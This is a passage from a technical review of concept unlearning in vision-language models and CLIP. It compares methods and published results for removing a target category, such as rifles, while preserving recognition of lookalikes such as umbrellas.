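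A weight in the encoder that responds to long dark shafts might have a gradient of 0.4 on rifles. If the protected set includes umbrellas, the weight's gradient on that set might be 0.5. The ratio of the squared gradients is then 0.64, and the forget term doesn't change the weight. Without umbrellas, the gradient on the protected set might be 0.1, which raises the ratio to 16, so the forget term changes the weight.

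Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation*, used the same model and benchmark but trained only the encoder and projector. They argue that the usual training signal weakens on its way back through the frozen language model, so they add one directly at the projector's output. For each retained image, the new features $f$ should stay close to the original model's features $t$:

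$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VKD}} = \|f - t\|^2$$

Wang and colleagues first remove neurons that respond mainly to the people to be forgotten, then combine this method, called visual knowledge distillation, with a weight mask like Huo and colleagues'. The table shows percentage accuracy on multiple-choice questions about a portrait. After the original model's result, the next three come from Huo and colleagues and the rest from Wang and colleagues.

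| Parts changed | Method | Forgotten people | Other fictitious people | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Language model and projector | MMUnlearner | 30.4 | 43.2 | 46.5 |
| Vision encoder | MMUnlearner | 33.6 | 42.4 | 38.3 |
| All | MMUnlearner | 31.2 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| All | No mask or distillation | 40.0 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Encoder and projector | No mask or distillation | 15.8 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
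| Encoder and projector | Mask | 33.2 | 39.1 | 40.5 |
| Encoder and projector | Distillation | 30.8 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
| Encoder and projector | Mask and distillation | 29.8 | 45.0 | 46.9 |

When Huo and colleagues changed only the encoder, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on the other fictitious people but by 9.1 points on celebrities. They attribute the larger loss to the mask, because the protected set contained no real-world images. Umbrellas would be in the same position if the engineers left them out of the protected set. Changing the language model and projector instead reduced accuracy on celebrities by only 0.9 points, even though celebrities were again missing from the protected set.

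Training the visual pathway without a mask or distillation was far worse, cutting the model's accuracy by more than half both on the people it was meant to forget and on everyone else. The matching whole-model run has the same figures as gradient difference, which includes an ordinary retain term, so this run probably included one too. If so, the retain term was not enough to keep the encoder's features usable.

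Distillation repaired most of the damage, including the lost accuracy on celebrities, whose photos it did not use. It may therefore also help with lookalikes outside the retain set. The weight on the distillation term needs careful tuning, because accuracy on celebrities rose at first and then fell as Wang and colleagues increased the weight.

Neither experiment tested lookalikes. The benchmark includes other people, but nobody selected them for their resemblance to the forgotten ones. The original model also answered fewer than half the questions correctly, which leaves little room to detect a loss in accuracy.

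A question without an image does not pass through the encoder or projector, so changing only those parts should leave the answer unchanged. Yet accuracy on text questions about the forgotten people fell from 38.4% to 33.0% in Huo and colleagues' encoder-only run, and to 24.0% in Wang and colleagues' run without a mask or distillation. Perhaps the test prompts included a placeholder image, or some other part of the model changed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison between components is only suggestive.

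Wang and colleagues also retrained the unlearned models on a fifth of the forgotten visual data. Accuracy on the forgotten people rose by 1.3 points for their method and by 8.3 points for MMUnlearner, which suggests their change to the visual pathway was harder to undo.

All these results concern knowledge that the researchers had only just added by fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared such knowledge with what models learn in their original training. Models forgot fictitious people and landmarks within the first pass over the unlearning data, but forgot real ones much more slowly. Models learn about rifles in their original training, so removing that knowledge will probably take a stronger update and do more damage than the results above indicate.

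### Whether perception survives a change to the encoder

A model that no longer names a person should still be able to recognize whether that person wears glasses. Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, tested whether it could after changing only the vision encoder.

Their method first finds a pattern of pixel changes that makes the original model answer "I don't know" to questions about who someone is. It then trains the encoder so that the unaltered photo produces the same features as the altered one. The update avoids directions in the encoder's weights that matter for recognizing other people. The method gets those directions from a statistic saved after the original training, so removal requires no retained photos.

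The idea rests on the observation that, inside the language model of both LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, questions about identity cluster by person, while questions about visible details cluster by type of question. A pixel pattern trained on four identity questions made LLaVA say "I don't know" to all the other identity questions, but to only 10% of the questions about visible details.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B after 5% of the MLLMU-Bench profiles were removed. The first column gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people. The second covers questions about visible details in the same people's photos and gives the percentage of answers that meant the same as the original model's.

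| Method | Questions about forgotten people | Visible details preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2 | – |
| AIM | 35.2 | 82.7 |
| NPO | 32.0 | 66.2 |
| MMUnlearner | 29.6 | 33.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 22.4 | 0.0 |

AIM preserved the most perception and removed the least. The percentages are consistent with a test of 125 questions, so the drop from 39.2% to 35.2% would be five questions. Across the four methods, each one that forgot more also lost more perception, so the table can't show whether AIM is more selective or just weaker.

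The forgetting is clearer on a second benchmark, ReMem. AIM cut exact answers about the forgotten people from 93.3% to 30.0%, but also cut those about the others from 100% to 76.7%. MMUnlearner, which trains on retained photos, reached 23.3% for the forgotten people and 96.1% for the others. AIM uses no photos of the others, which evidently makes it harder to preserve answers about them. Lee and colleagues did not report results from the perception test on this benchmark.

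The check works less well for rifles than for people. With a person, "Who is this?" and "Is this person wearing glasses?" are different kinds of question. With objects, the model must fail to answer "What is this?" for a rifle but answer the same question correctly for an umbrella. Questions about colour or position would show that the encoder still works in general, but only a naming question would show that it still recognises the umbrella.

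### When the projector drifts

The projector is small, but every image feature passes through it. In *SineProject*, Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025) tracked the projector during safety unlearning on SAFEERASER. They froze LLaVA's vision encoder and trained the projector together with LoRA matrices in the language model.

The measure of stability was the condition number. Some combinations of weight changes alter a network's output a lot and others barely alter it, and the condition number is the ratio between the two extremes. It exceeded a million for the projector's second layer during ordinary unlearning. A ratio that high makes updates hard to control, because a step small enough for the sensitive directions has almost no effect in the others. The representations of matching images and captions also became less similar.

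SineProject keeps the original weights $W$ fixed and adds a bounded correction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \sin(\Delta W)$$

Training adjusts $\Delta W$, and no weight can move by more than one from its original value. The condition number stayed below 1,000. Refusals of harmless images fell from 30.3% to 25.8% on the 7B model, averaged over three runs, and from 27.3% to 25.1% on the 13B model. Both models still refused almost all harmful questions.

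The unstable projector seems to play a smaller part in the needless refusals than Garg and colleagues suggest. On the 7B model, Prompt Decouple Loss had already reduced the refusal rate by about 70 points, and improving the projector's condition number by a factor of more than 1,000 reduced it by only another 4.5. The test used SAFEERASER's harmless images, which are not lookalikes, so the improvement is little evidence of whether the model can tell an umbrella from a rifle.

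### Swapping parts to find the damage

Engineers can test the projector's role directly by putting the old one back. *VL-Eraser* (2026) uses this to ask whether gradient ascent erases knowledge or only breaks the connection between images and text. After unlearning, the researchers reload the original projector and repeat the test. They also ask text-only questions to see what the language model still knows. They score forgetting as

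$$1 - \frac{\text{performance after unlearning}}{\text{performance before unlearning}}$$

Suppose a model names 80% of rifles before unlearning and 8% afterwards, which gives a score of 0.9. If it names 60% when the old projector is restored, the score drops to 0.25, and most of the apparent forgetting was in the projector. *VL-Eraser* concludes that the usual methods tend to disrupt the alignment between images and text, which makes forgetting incomplete. Its own method trains the unwanted knowledge into a small set of added weights and then subtracts them from the model.

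The same swap can show which part of the model is responsible for lost accuracy on lookalikes. In a hypothetical example, accuracy on umbrellas falls from 90% to 55%, and putting the original projector back raises it to 85%. The projector then accounts for most of the loss. If accuracy stays at 55%, the projector may still be responsible, because the language model may have adapted to the changed projector during training and now process the original features incorrectly. The engineers can check this with the reverse swap, putting the unlearned projector into the original model. If accuracy on umbrellas falls there too, the projector alone can cause the damage.

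They can do the same with the encoder and the language model. They should test both rifles and umbrellas in every swap, because the part that restores recognition of one may also restore recognition of the other.

### Whether forgetting crosses between text and images

Text is cheaper to collect than labelled photos, so a company might hope to remove the rifle category from a model using text alone. Chakraborty and colleagues reported in 2024 that gradient ascent on text greatly reduced harmful answers to requests with images, across seven datasets. They tested one family of models and only checked whether unlearning on text carried over to images.

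Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, tested whether unlearning transfers from text to images and from images to text in three older models with different designs. LLaVA-1.5 still gave harmful answers to 0.4% of harmful image requests after text-only unlearning, and to 13.9% of harmful text requests after unlearning with images. Concentrating the update on the blocks that most influence this transfer reduced the 13.9% to 1.4%. The strength of the transfer depended heavily on how each model combines images with text.

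*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) found the opposite pattern for facts. Its benchmark, UNLINK-VL, covers 250 real entities, including people, landmarks and films. Each question has one version that names the entity and one that shows a picture of it. Text-only unlearning transferred poorly to the picture questions, while unlearning with pictures transferred better to the text questions.

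The difference may come from the tasks, neither of which is the same as naming an object in a photo. Balaji and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests, and a language model can detect harmful content in either words or images. Liu and colleagues wanted a model to forget a fact such as someone's birthplace. Training on the person's name weakens the path from the name to the fact, but the model may still reach the fact from a photo by another path.

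UNLINK-VL also has questions about 500 related entities that the model should still know. The next table shows how many points of accuracy Qwen3-VL-8B lost on picture questions after full training. Preference training teaches the model to favour a false answer over the true one.

| Method | Text-only: targets | Text-only: related | With pictures: targets | With pictures: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
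| Gradient ascent | 8.4 | 17.0 | 30.2 | 19.3 |
| Preference training | 6.8 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 10.0 |
| NPO | 11.6 | 11.9 | 37.4 | 14.7 |
| Refusal training | 10.0 | 9.1 | 33.8 | 10.9 |

Text-only gradient ascent reduced performance on picture questions about related entities twice as much as on those about the targets. With the other methods, the two losses were about equal. Adding pictures made the loss on related entities slightly worse, but it removed three to four times as much of the target knowledge. Text-only removal looks like a poor choice for a photo service, because on images it harms knowledge of related entities more readily than it removes knowledge of the targets.

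General benchmarks would not have revealed this. Liu and colleagues ran them on models trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. After text-only gradient ascent, accuracy on picture questions about related entities fell by 8 points. Scores for reading text in images and for avoiding invented objects changed by less than half a point, although scores on science questions did fall. The related entities come from a database of facts, so they are close in meaning to the removed ones but don't necessarily look like them.

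### Losing the link or losing the knowledge

A model may stop recognising rifles in photos yet still answer written questions about them. Chew and colleagues built the GEMMU benchmark to distinguish this outcome from the loss of the whole concept. It covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and tests each removal method on new photos. If the model fails only the image questions, the method has cut the link from appearance to knowledge, but if it also fails the text questions, the method has removed more of the concept itself.

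The results below are percentage accuracies for Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions. At one layer, RMU pushes the features of examples in the forget set towards a random vector and holds those of examples in the retain set in place. SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it on the retain set.

| Method | Forgotten, image | Forgotten, text | Retained, image |
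|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| RMU | 2.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| SCRUB | 3.1 | 41.2 | 84.1 |
| Gradient difference | 13.9 | 31.1 | 56.7 |

RMU almost completely broke the link and kept nearly all the written knowledge. That would be enough for a photo service that only needs to stop labelling rifles, but not for a company that wants to remove instructions for building them, because those remain available through text. Gradient difference removed more of the concept but lowered the score on the retained images by 30 points.

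Chew and colleagues conclude that the model no longer recognises the forgotten things after RMU. Its score of 2.5% doesn't quite support that, because guessing would give 25% with four options. The model may be avoiding the right answer or giving no valid one, so some recognition may remain.

The retained concepts only partly test whether the model still recognizes lookalikes. Some of the retained fruits and cars must resemble forgotten ones, but the published scores average over all four subject areas, and the training included other photos of the same retained concepts. The benchmark already has the images needed for a better test. Someone could make the model forget one fruit, leave its closest lookalike out of the retain set, and report accuracy on that lookalike separately for changes to the encoder, the projector and the language model.

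## Methods that protect lookalikes during unlearning

### Adding lookalikes to the retain set

The most direct way to protect lookalikes such as umbrellas, tripods and power drills is to put photos of them in the retain set, paired with the correct names or the original model's answers. Most of the extra work is collecting the photos.

Unlearning without a retain set is risky. *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models* (2025) tried it with a large CLIP model. Methods based on gradient ascent made the model forget most effectively on a collection of pet photos, but significantly lowered accuracy on fine-grained categories that the model was supposed to keep.

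A retain set mostly protects what is in it. In an experiment in *ICED*, CLIP was trained to forget the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10 using only a forget term, and its accuracy on the other nine classes fell from 66.6% to 40.5%. Adding ordinary training on those nine classes raised it to 70.9%, above the original model, so testing only those classes would have missed the losses elsewhere. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 41.8%, 12 points below the original model, and accuracy on food photos fell further, from 71.6% to 66.0%.

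Li and colleagues say that listing every neighbour of a target by hand is infeasible. For rifles, the list would have to cover objects that share a rifle's shape, its usual background or the way people hold it, and objects that only the model treats as similar. Even a listed object isn't fully protected, because new photos of it differ from the ones in training. Giving the retain term more weight can also undo some of the unlearning. In the aeroplane experiment, it gradually brought back recognition of aeroplanes.

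### Local teacher distillation

Dolgova and Stich reduce the mismatch between random labels and a retrained model's predictions by taking the labels from a small model, called the teacher:

1. Rank the retained images by how similar their features are to the average of the forget set, and keep the closest $k$.
2. Train the teacher on those images with their correct labels.
3. Run the teacher on the forget set, keep its three highest probabilities for each image and rescale them to sum to one.
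4. Train the original model on the retained images with their correct labels and on the forgotten images with the teacher's probabilities.

If the target is the whole rifle category, the teacher learns from images of objects such as umbrellas, tripods and walking sticks, and its training data doesn't include the label "rifle". It might give a rifle photo probabilities of 0.5 for "tripod", 0.3 for "walking stick" and 0.2 for "umbrella".

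A simplified case shows why the teacher needs nearby images. If the teacher learns from a single image whose features have cosine similarity $c$ to those of the forgotten image, it cannot account for a fraction $1-c^2$ of the squared length of the forgotten image's features. This fraction is 64% at $c = 0.6$ and just under 10% at $c = 0.95$.

The table shows the results when half of CIFAR-100's couch images were the forget set. Accuracies are in per cent.

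| Method | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 | 1,559 s |
| Random labels | 88.2 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 154 s |
| Teacher trained on closest images | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 | 227 s |
| Teacher trained on random images | 97.6 | 20.0 | 37.6 | not given |

The teacher trained on the closest images brought the model much nearer to the reference on retained and deleted couches, in about a seventh of the time. But on new couches, the model's accuracy was 6.6 points below the reference and also lower than with random labels. The gap to the reference is about two standard errors over five runs, so it may be partly chance, but it matters because a photo service receives new photos.

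The method also does not protect precision, since the model may learn to label rifles as tripods, as a retrained model might. One step requires training on retained images, but engineers rarely have CLIP's original training data. A mixed forget set would probably need several teachers. Dolgova and Stich tested the method only on image classifiers.

### Self-generated proximal visual tokens

Li and colleagues try to protect the target's neighbours without collecting any photos of them. They alter the image features of the target itself and train the model to keep its old answers on the altered versions. For a schnauzer, the method works as follows:

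1. The vision encoder turns a schnauzer photo into one vector per patch. Attention scores show which patches matter most to the question about the dog's name, and the method selects those.
2. A schedule sets a cosine similarity $s$, which moves between 1 and a lower limit over 20 training steps. The limit is the average similarity between the target's photos and 100 unrelated ones.
3. The method rotates each selected vector until its cosine similarity to the original is exactly $s$. For a vector $v$ of length one and a random direction $n$ at right angles to it, the result is

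$$\tilde v = v\cos\theta + n\sin\theta, \qquad \theta = \arccos s$$

4. A frozen copy of the original model processes the rotated vectors, and a KL penalty trains the unlearned model to match its output. Gradient ascent continues on the unaltered photo.

The 20 steps run on a single A100 graphics processor.

The gain is modest. On InternVL3-8B, unlearning reduced accuracy on the six breeds related to the schnauzer from 98.9% to 48.3% with gradient ascent and to 52.9% with this method. The method therefore prevented less than a tenth of the loss, and with 600 photos, the 4.6-point gap could be partly chance. It worked better on LLaVA-13B, where accuracy was 72.0% before unlearning, 63.0% after gradient ascent and 71.6% after this method. But gradient ascent with an ordinary KL penalty reached 69.2% on that model.

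The random direction may explain why the method has so little effect. LLaVA's vision vectors have 1,024 entries, and a random direction in a space that large is nearly at right angles to any given direction. Suppose an umbrella's features have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a rifle's. If the rifle vector is rotated in a random direction until its similarity to the original is 0.6, its similarity to the umbrella falls to about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so it resembles the umbrella less than the unaltered rifle did. Real lookalikes differ from the target in specific ways that random rotations rarely reproduce.

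The penalty can also hinder forgetting. When $s$ is close to 1, the original model probably still names the target, and the penalty trains the unlearned model to do the same. Li and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 3.0, and at the highest weight the unlearned model still named the target 16% of the time.

### Null-space projection in two dimensions

Null-space projection restricts updates to directions that do not affect the features of retained examples. Two unit feature vectors can illustrate the drawback. Let the lookalike be $r = (1, 0)$ and the target $f = (c, \sqrt{1-c^2})$, so that their cosine similarity is $c$. The model scores an image $x$ as $\theta \cdot x$.

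An ordinary step to lower the target's score changes $\theta$ by $-\eta f$. The target's score falls by $\eta$ and the lookalike's by $\eta c$. To protect the lookalike, remove the part of the step that lies along $r$:

$$Pf = f - (r\cdot f)\,r = (0, \sqrt{1-c^2})$$

The new step is $-\eta Pf$, which changes the two scores by

$$-\eta\, r\cdot Pf = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\eta\, f\cdot Pf = -\eta(1-c^2)$$

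The lookalike's score stays the same, and a fraction $1-c^2$ of the effect on the target remains.

| Cosine similarity | Effect on the target that remains | Step size needed for the same forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.01 times |
| 0.6 | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | 36% | 2.8 times |
| 0.95 | 9.75% | 10.3 times |

Li and colleagues compared Joe Biden with seven other subjects and found cosine similarities between about 0.4 and 0.7. At a similarity of 0.7, 51% of the effect would remain.

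A larger step can make up for the lost effect, but it also affects unprotected images more. For example, a new umbrella photo at (0.96, 0.28) is close to the protected one. With $c = 0.6$, lowering the rifle's score by 1 lowers the new photo's score by 0.80 without the projection and by 0.35 with it. With $c = 0.95$, the drops are 1.00 and 0.90. For a very close lookalike, the projection protects the photo used to build it but gives little protection to other photos of the same object.

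Each further lookalike can take away more of the update. If two lookalikes are at right angles to each other and each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the target, protecting both leaves $1 - 0.25 - 0.25 = 50\%$. For a large retain set, singular value decomposition finds the main directions $U$ of the retained features, and the projection is

$$P = I - UU^\top$$

If the retained examples span every direction, no update is possible. Practical methods therefore allow updates along directions that are only weakly present in the retained examples, which makes the protection approximate.

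### Null-space projection in object detectors

In *Unlearning without Forgetting*, Wu, Su and colleagues (CVPR 2026) applied the idea to open-vocabulary detectors, which draw boxes around whatever objects a text prompt names. Their method, SafeDetect, turns the names of the retained concepts into text vectors with 768 entries, finds the vectors' main directions, and keeps training updates at right angles to them. The training objective also evens out the detector's scores for the forgotten concepts and pushes image features away from the matching text.

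Finding the directions for 100 concepts takes about 0.01 seconds. The whole procedure took 13.2 GPU-hours, compared with 22.0 for NPO.

The supplement to *Unlearning without Forgetting* also tests different sizes of retain set. The researchers halved the list of retained concepts and then doubled it by adding concepts with similar meanings. The table gives mean average precision, which is higher when a detector finds the right objects and places the boxes accurately. The forget set is 1% of the concepts. LVIS is a separate detection test.

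| Retained concepts used | Forgotten | Retained | LVIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.0 | 20.7 | not given |
| 49 | 16.1 | 15.7 | 35.6 |
| 99 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 38.5 |
| 198, including similar concepts | 18.5 | 16.5 | 38.4 |

Adding the similar concepts barely changed retention and slightly weakened forgetting. The retained score doesn't measure accuracy on the added concepts separately, so protecting lookalikes could still be useful. Larger lists of up to 5,000 concepts, which left out near-duplicates of the forgotten ones, didn't help much either. The LVIS score was 38.6 with 500 concepts and 37.8 with 5,000.

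The projection itself helps. When the forget set was 15% of the concepts, the score on 1,191 unrelated LVIS classes fell from 44.6 to 34.3 without the projection and to 39.1 with it. Forgetting was also stronger with it.

Wu and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the scores of retained concepts exactly unchanged, yet the retained score in the table fell by a fifth. The proof treats the detector as a linear map applied to text vectors, whereas the real detector has many nonlinear layers and training also changes how it processes images. The projection also relies on names, so it doesn't account for the similar shapes of umbrellas and rifles, because "umbrella" and "rifle" are far apart in meaning. For near-synonyms such as "person" and "human", Wu and colleagues report that almost no room remains for forgetting, as the two-dimensional example predicts at $c = 0.95$.

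### Null-space projection in vision-language models

The group behind visual knowledge distillation has since built a projection from image features. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, run retained photos through the vision encoder and projector and record the features that enter each layer. They find the directions in which those features have the smallest average squared size. The update to each layer's weights is a product of two small matrices,

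$$\Delta W = BA$$

where $A$ contains those directions and stays fixed, and only $B$ changes during training. For a retained photo with features $x$, $Ax$ is close to zero, so the update has almost no effect. The forgetting objective moves the target's features away from their original position and towards the average of the retained photos.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the fictitious people in MLLMU-Bench.

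| Method | Forgotten people | Other fictitious people | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| No projection | 32.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| Null-space projection | 29.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |

The comparison with random directions suggests that the benefit comes from the choice of directions, not just from training fewer weights. The protection was weaker on another model and benchmark, Qwen2-VL-7B on UMU-Bench, where accuracy fell from 71.8% to 63.3% on the retained people's photos and from 48.0% to 36.1% on real-world images. Neither test used objects or selected lookalikes.

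Because the method averages over all retained photos, it could leave rare lookalikes exposed. Suppose umbrella photos make up 0.1% of the total and are the only ones that use a certain direction, with a strength of 1. The average squared strength in that direction is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for a direction that every photo uses with a strength of 0.1. The method would protect the second direction first and might treat the umbrella direction as free to change. Engineers could correct this by giving lookalikes more weight in the average.

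A different projection removes the target's own directions and needs no retained photos. *Selective, Controlled and Domain-Agnostic Unlearning in Pretrained CLIP* (Mishra, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) starts with the text vector for each class to forget, creates an artificial image that matches it, and computes that image's vector. It then removes the directions of the text and image vectors from CLIP's image output, without training the model. *Erasing CLIP Memories* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar projection.

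In this version, removing the target from the output also removes whatever the lookalike shares with it. If an umbrella photo and its caption have the same vector, and that vector has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the removed rifle direction, their score falls from 1 to $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$ before any rescaling.

The published results suggest that the damage grows with the number of classes removed. Removing three of the seven classes in PACS, a small collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, lowered accuracy on the retained classes by at most 0.7 points. Removing 20 of 40 classes in the larger DomainNet lowered it from 92.0% to 80.8% on clip art and from 97.3% to 91.8% on photos. Mishra and colleagues describe retained accuracy as consistent before and after unlearning, which fits the PACS results but not the DomainNet results. They chose the DomainNet classes at random, so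 accuracy might fall further on retained classes that closely resemble the removed ones.

### Choosing one layer

SLUG, the method of Cai and colleagues, limits damage by changing a single layer. It computes the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss once, then scores each layer $l$ on two measures:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \cos\big(\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

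A good layer has high importance, meaning a small change to it has a large effect on the target, and low alignment, meaning the change has little effect on retained examples. SLUG keeps the layers that no other layer beats on both measures. It then moves the chosen layer's weights in a straight line along the forget gradient. A binary search with ten trials sets the distance, checking accuracy on a small validation sample each time.

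This takes little compute because it needs only one pass over each set to calculate the gradients. In the celebrity tests, scores within the same domain fell by about 3 points. The revolver test had no baseline for related classes.

The alignment measure can miss harm to lookalikes because it uses the average gradient over the retain set. Cai and colleagues' retain set has about 7,900 images. If eight showed umbrellas, they would contribute about 0.1% of the average, so a layer could score well even if changing it badly damaged umbrella recognition. A simple fix would be to compute a separate gradient for lookalikes. The binary search could also check lookalike accuracy at each trial.

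### Choosing features or concepts

Some methods target units smaller than a layer. *Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning* weakens the small set of encoder channels most responsible for a class, without further training. *SAUCE* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a feature vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Individual entries often correspond to recognisable things, such as trains or violins.

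The researchers train the autoencoder on ImageNet photos at the second-to-last layer of the vision encoder. To find the entries for a target, they compare photos that contain it ($D_c$) with photos that don't ($D_{nc}$). If $\mu_i$ is the average activation of entry $i$, its score is

$$S_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_c)} - \frac{\mu_i(D_{nc})}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_{nc})}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. Whenever the model processes an image, SAUCE multiplies the highest-scoring entries by −0.5 and converts the list back into a feature vector. The model's own weights stay the same, so SAUCE suppresses the knowledge without removing it.

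Training the autoencoder took 54 hours on one H100 processor for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 72 hours for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Unlearning another target only requires choosing new entries.

The choice of comparison photos could determine whether removing rifles weakens recognition of umbrellas. Suppose an entry for long dark shafts makes up 4% of the activation on rifle photos, 3.5% on umbrella photos and 0.1% on ordinary photos. SAUCE may select the entry if the comparison is with ordinary photos, where it scores 0.039, but probably not if the comparison is with umbrella photos, where it scores only 0.005. If SAUCE selects the entry, an activation of 2 on an umbrella photo becomes −1, which may disturb recognition more than setting it to zero would.

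The concepts in the experiments include a cannon, as well as cats and tigers, which look alike. On LLaVA, SAUCE scored 90.6% on a retention measure called IRA (usually short for in-domain retain accuracy). Gradient ascent scored 53.6%, and the best of the other methods scored 84.7%. These scores are averages across 30 objects and sports scenes, so they don't show whether the model could still recognise tigers after forgetting cats.

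ICED separates the concepts within each image of the forget set. ChatGPT lists what the images contain, and CLIP's text encoder turns each term into a vector. The method then looks for a small set of non-negative weights $w$ that reproduces the image's vector $z$ from the matrix of concept vectors $C$:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k w_k$$

ICED gives weights to the concepts in a photo, so a hunting photo might get 0.5 for "rifle", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.2 for "forest". To unlearn "rifle", ICED sets the weights for that word and its synonyms to zero, rebuilds the photo's vector from the remaining concepts and trains the image encoder to produce a vector close to the rebuilt one. A forget term separates the target from the remaining content, and a retain term trains on other photos. Training takes five passes over the data.

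In the aeroplane experiment, adding the rebuilding term to the forget term raised ImageNet accuracy from 41.8% to 49.6% without using any retained photos. The retain term alone had not changed accuracy. The next table shows the results, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 version of CLIP made to forget box turtles. The three-stage method is the one Zhang and colleagues tested on monkeys and turtles.

| Method | Box turtles | Three other kinds of turtle | All ImageNet | ObjectNet |
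|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0 | 48.7 | 51.9 | 25.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 14.5 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 14.2 |
| Three-stage method | 0.0 | 44.7 | 47.3 | 17.0 |
| ICED | 1.2 | 50.7 | 50.4 | 20.9 |

ICED has the best retention in every column, but the other turtles were in its retain set, so their accuracy is weak evidence about lookalikes left out of training. On ObjectNet's household objects, which were not in the retain set, accuracy fell by about a fifth.

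ICED protects objects that appear alongside the target more directly than it protects lookalikes. The dog and the forest get their own weights because they are in the hunting photo, while an umbrella is not in the photo and may never enter the vocabulary. A theorem in *ICED* shows that another concept's score can change by at most the overlap between that concept and the target, multiplied by the target's total weight. If "umbrella" and "rifle" overlap by 0.6 and the rifle's total weight is 0.5, the score for "umbrella" on that photo can change by up to 0.3. The bound applies to an idealised deletion, but it leads to the same conclusion as the two-dimensional example, that overlapping concepts are harder to separate.

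### Choosing a method and a stopping point

Engineers can narrow the options by measuring the cosine similarity between the target and its lookalikes at the layer they plan to change. At 0.6, null-space projection keeps most of the update and is worth trying alongside a retain set that includes lookalikes. At 0.95, it removes too much of the update, and the engineers should consider whether the lookalike belongs in the target category. If the model still recognises umbrellas but refuses to discuss them, Prompt Decouple Loss is a better fit than any of these methods.

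Engineers should choose the final version of the model by its measured accuracy. Before training, they set the highest acceptable accuracy on rifles and the largest acceptable drop in accuracy on any one lookalike. They save the model every few steps and test each saved version on new photos. They reject versions that still recognise too many rifles, then choose the remaining version whose largest drop on any lookalike is smallest.

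In the invented example below, accuracy on rifles must be 5% or less, and no lookalike may lose more than 8 points. The retain set included umbrellas and tripods but not power drills.

| Version | Rifles | Umbrellas | Tripods | Power drills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 90 | 88 | 92 |
| Retain set only, step 10 | 20 | 89 | 87 | 90 |
| Retain set only, step 15 | 4 | 87 | 84 | 78 |
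| With null-space projection, step 20 | 9 | 90 | 88 | 90 |
| With null-space projection, step 30 | 4 | 88 | 86 | 86 |

Two versions remove enough rifle recognition. The version without the projection loses 14 points on power drills, although umbrellas and tripods appear safe. The version with the projection, from step 30, loses at most 6 points on any lookalike. The engineers would choose that version and stop training, since further training could remove at most another 4 points of rifle recognition. If no version had met both limits, they would have to try another method or openly relax one of the limits.

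Picking the best of many versions favours lucky results, so the engineers should test the chosen version again on photos not used in training or selection, including photos of at least one lookalike they haven't used before.
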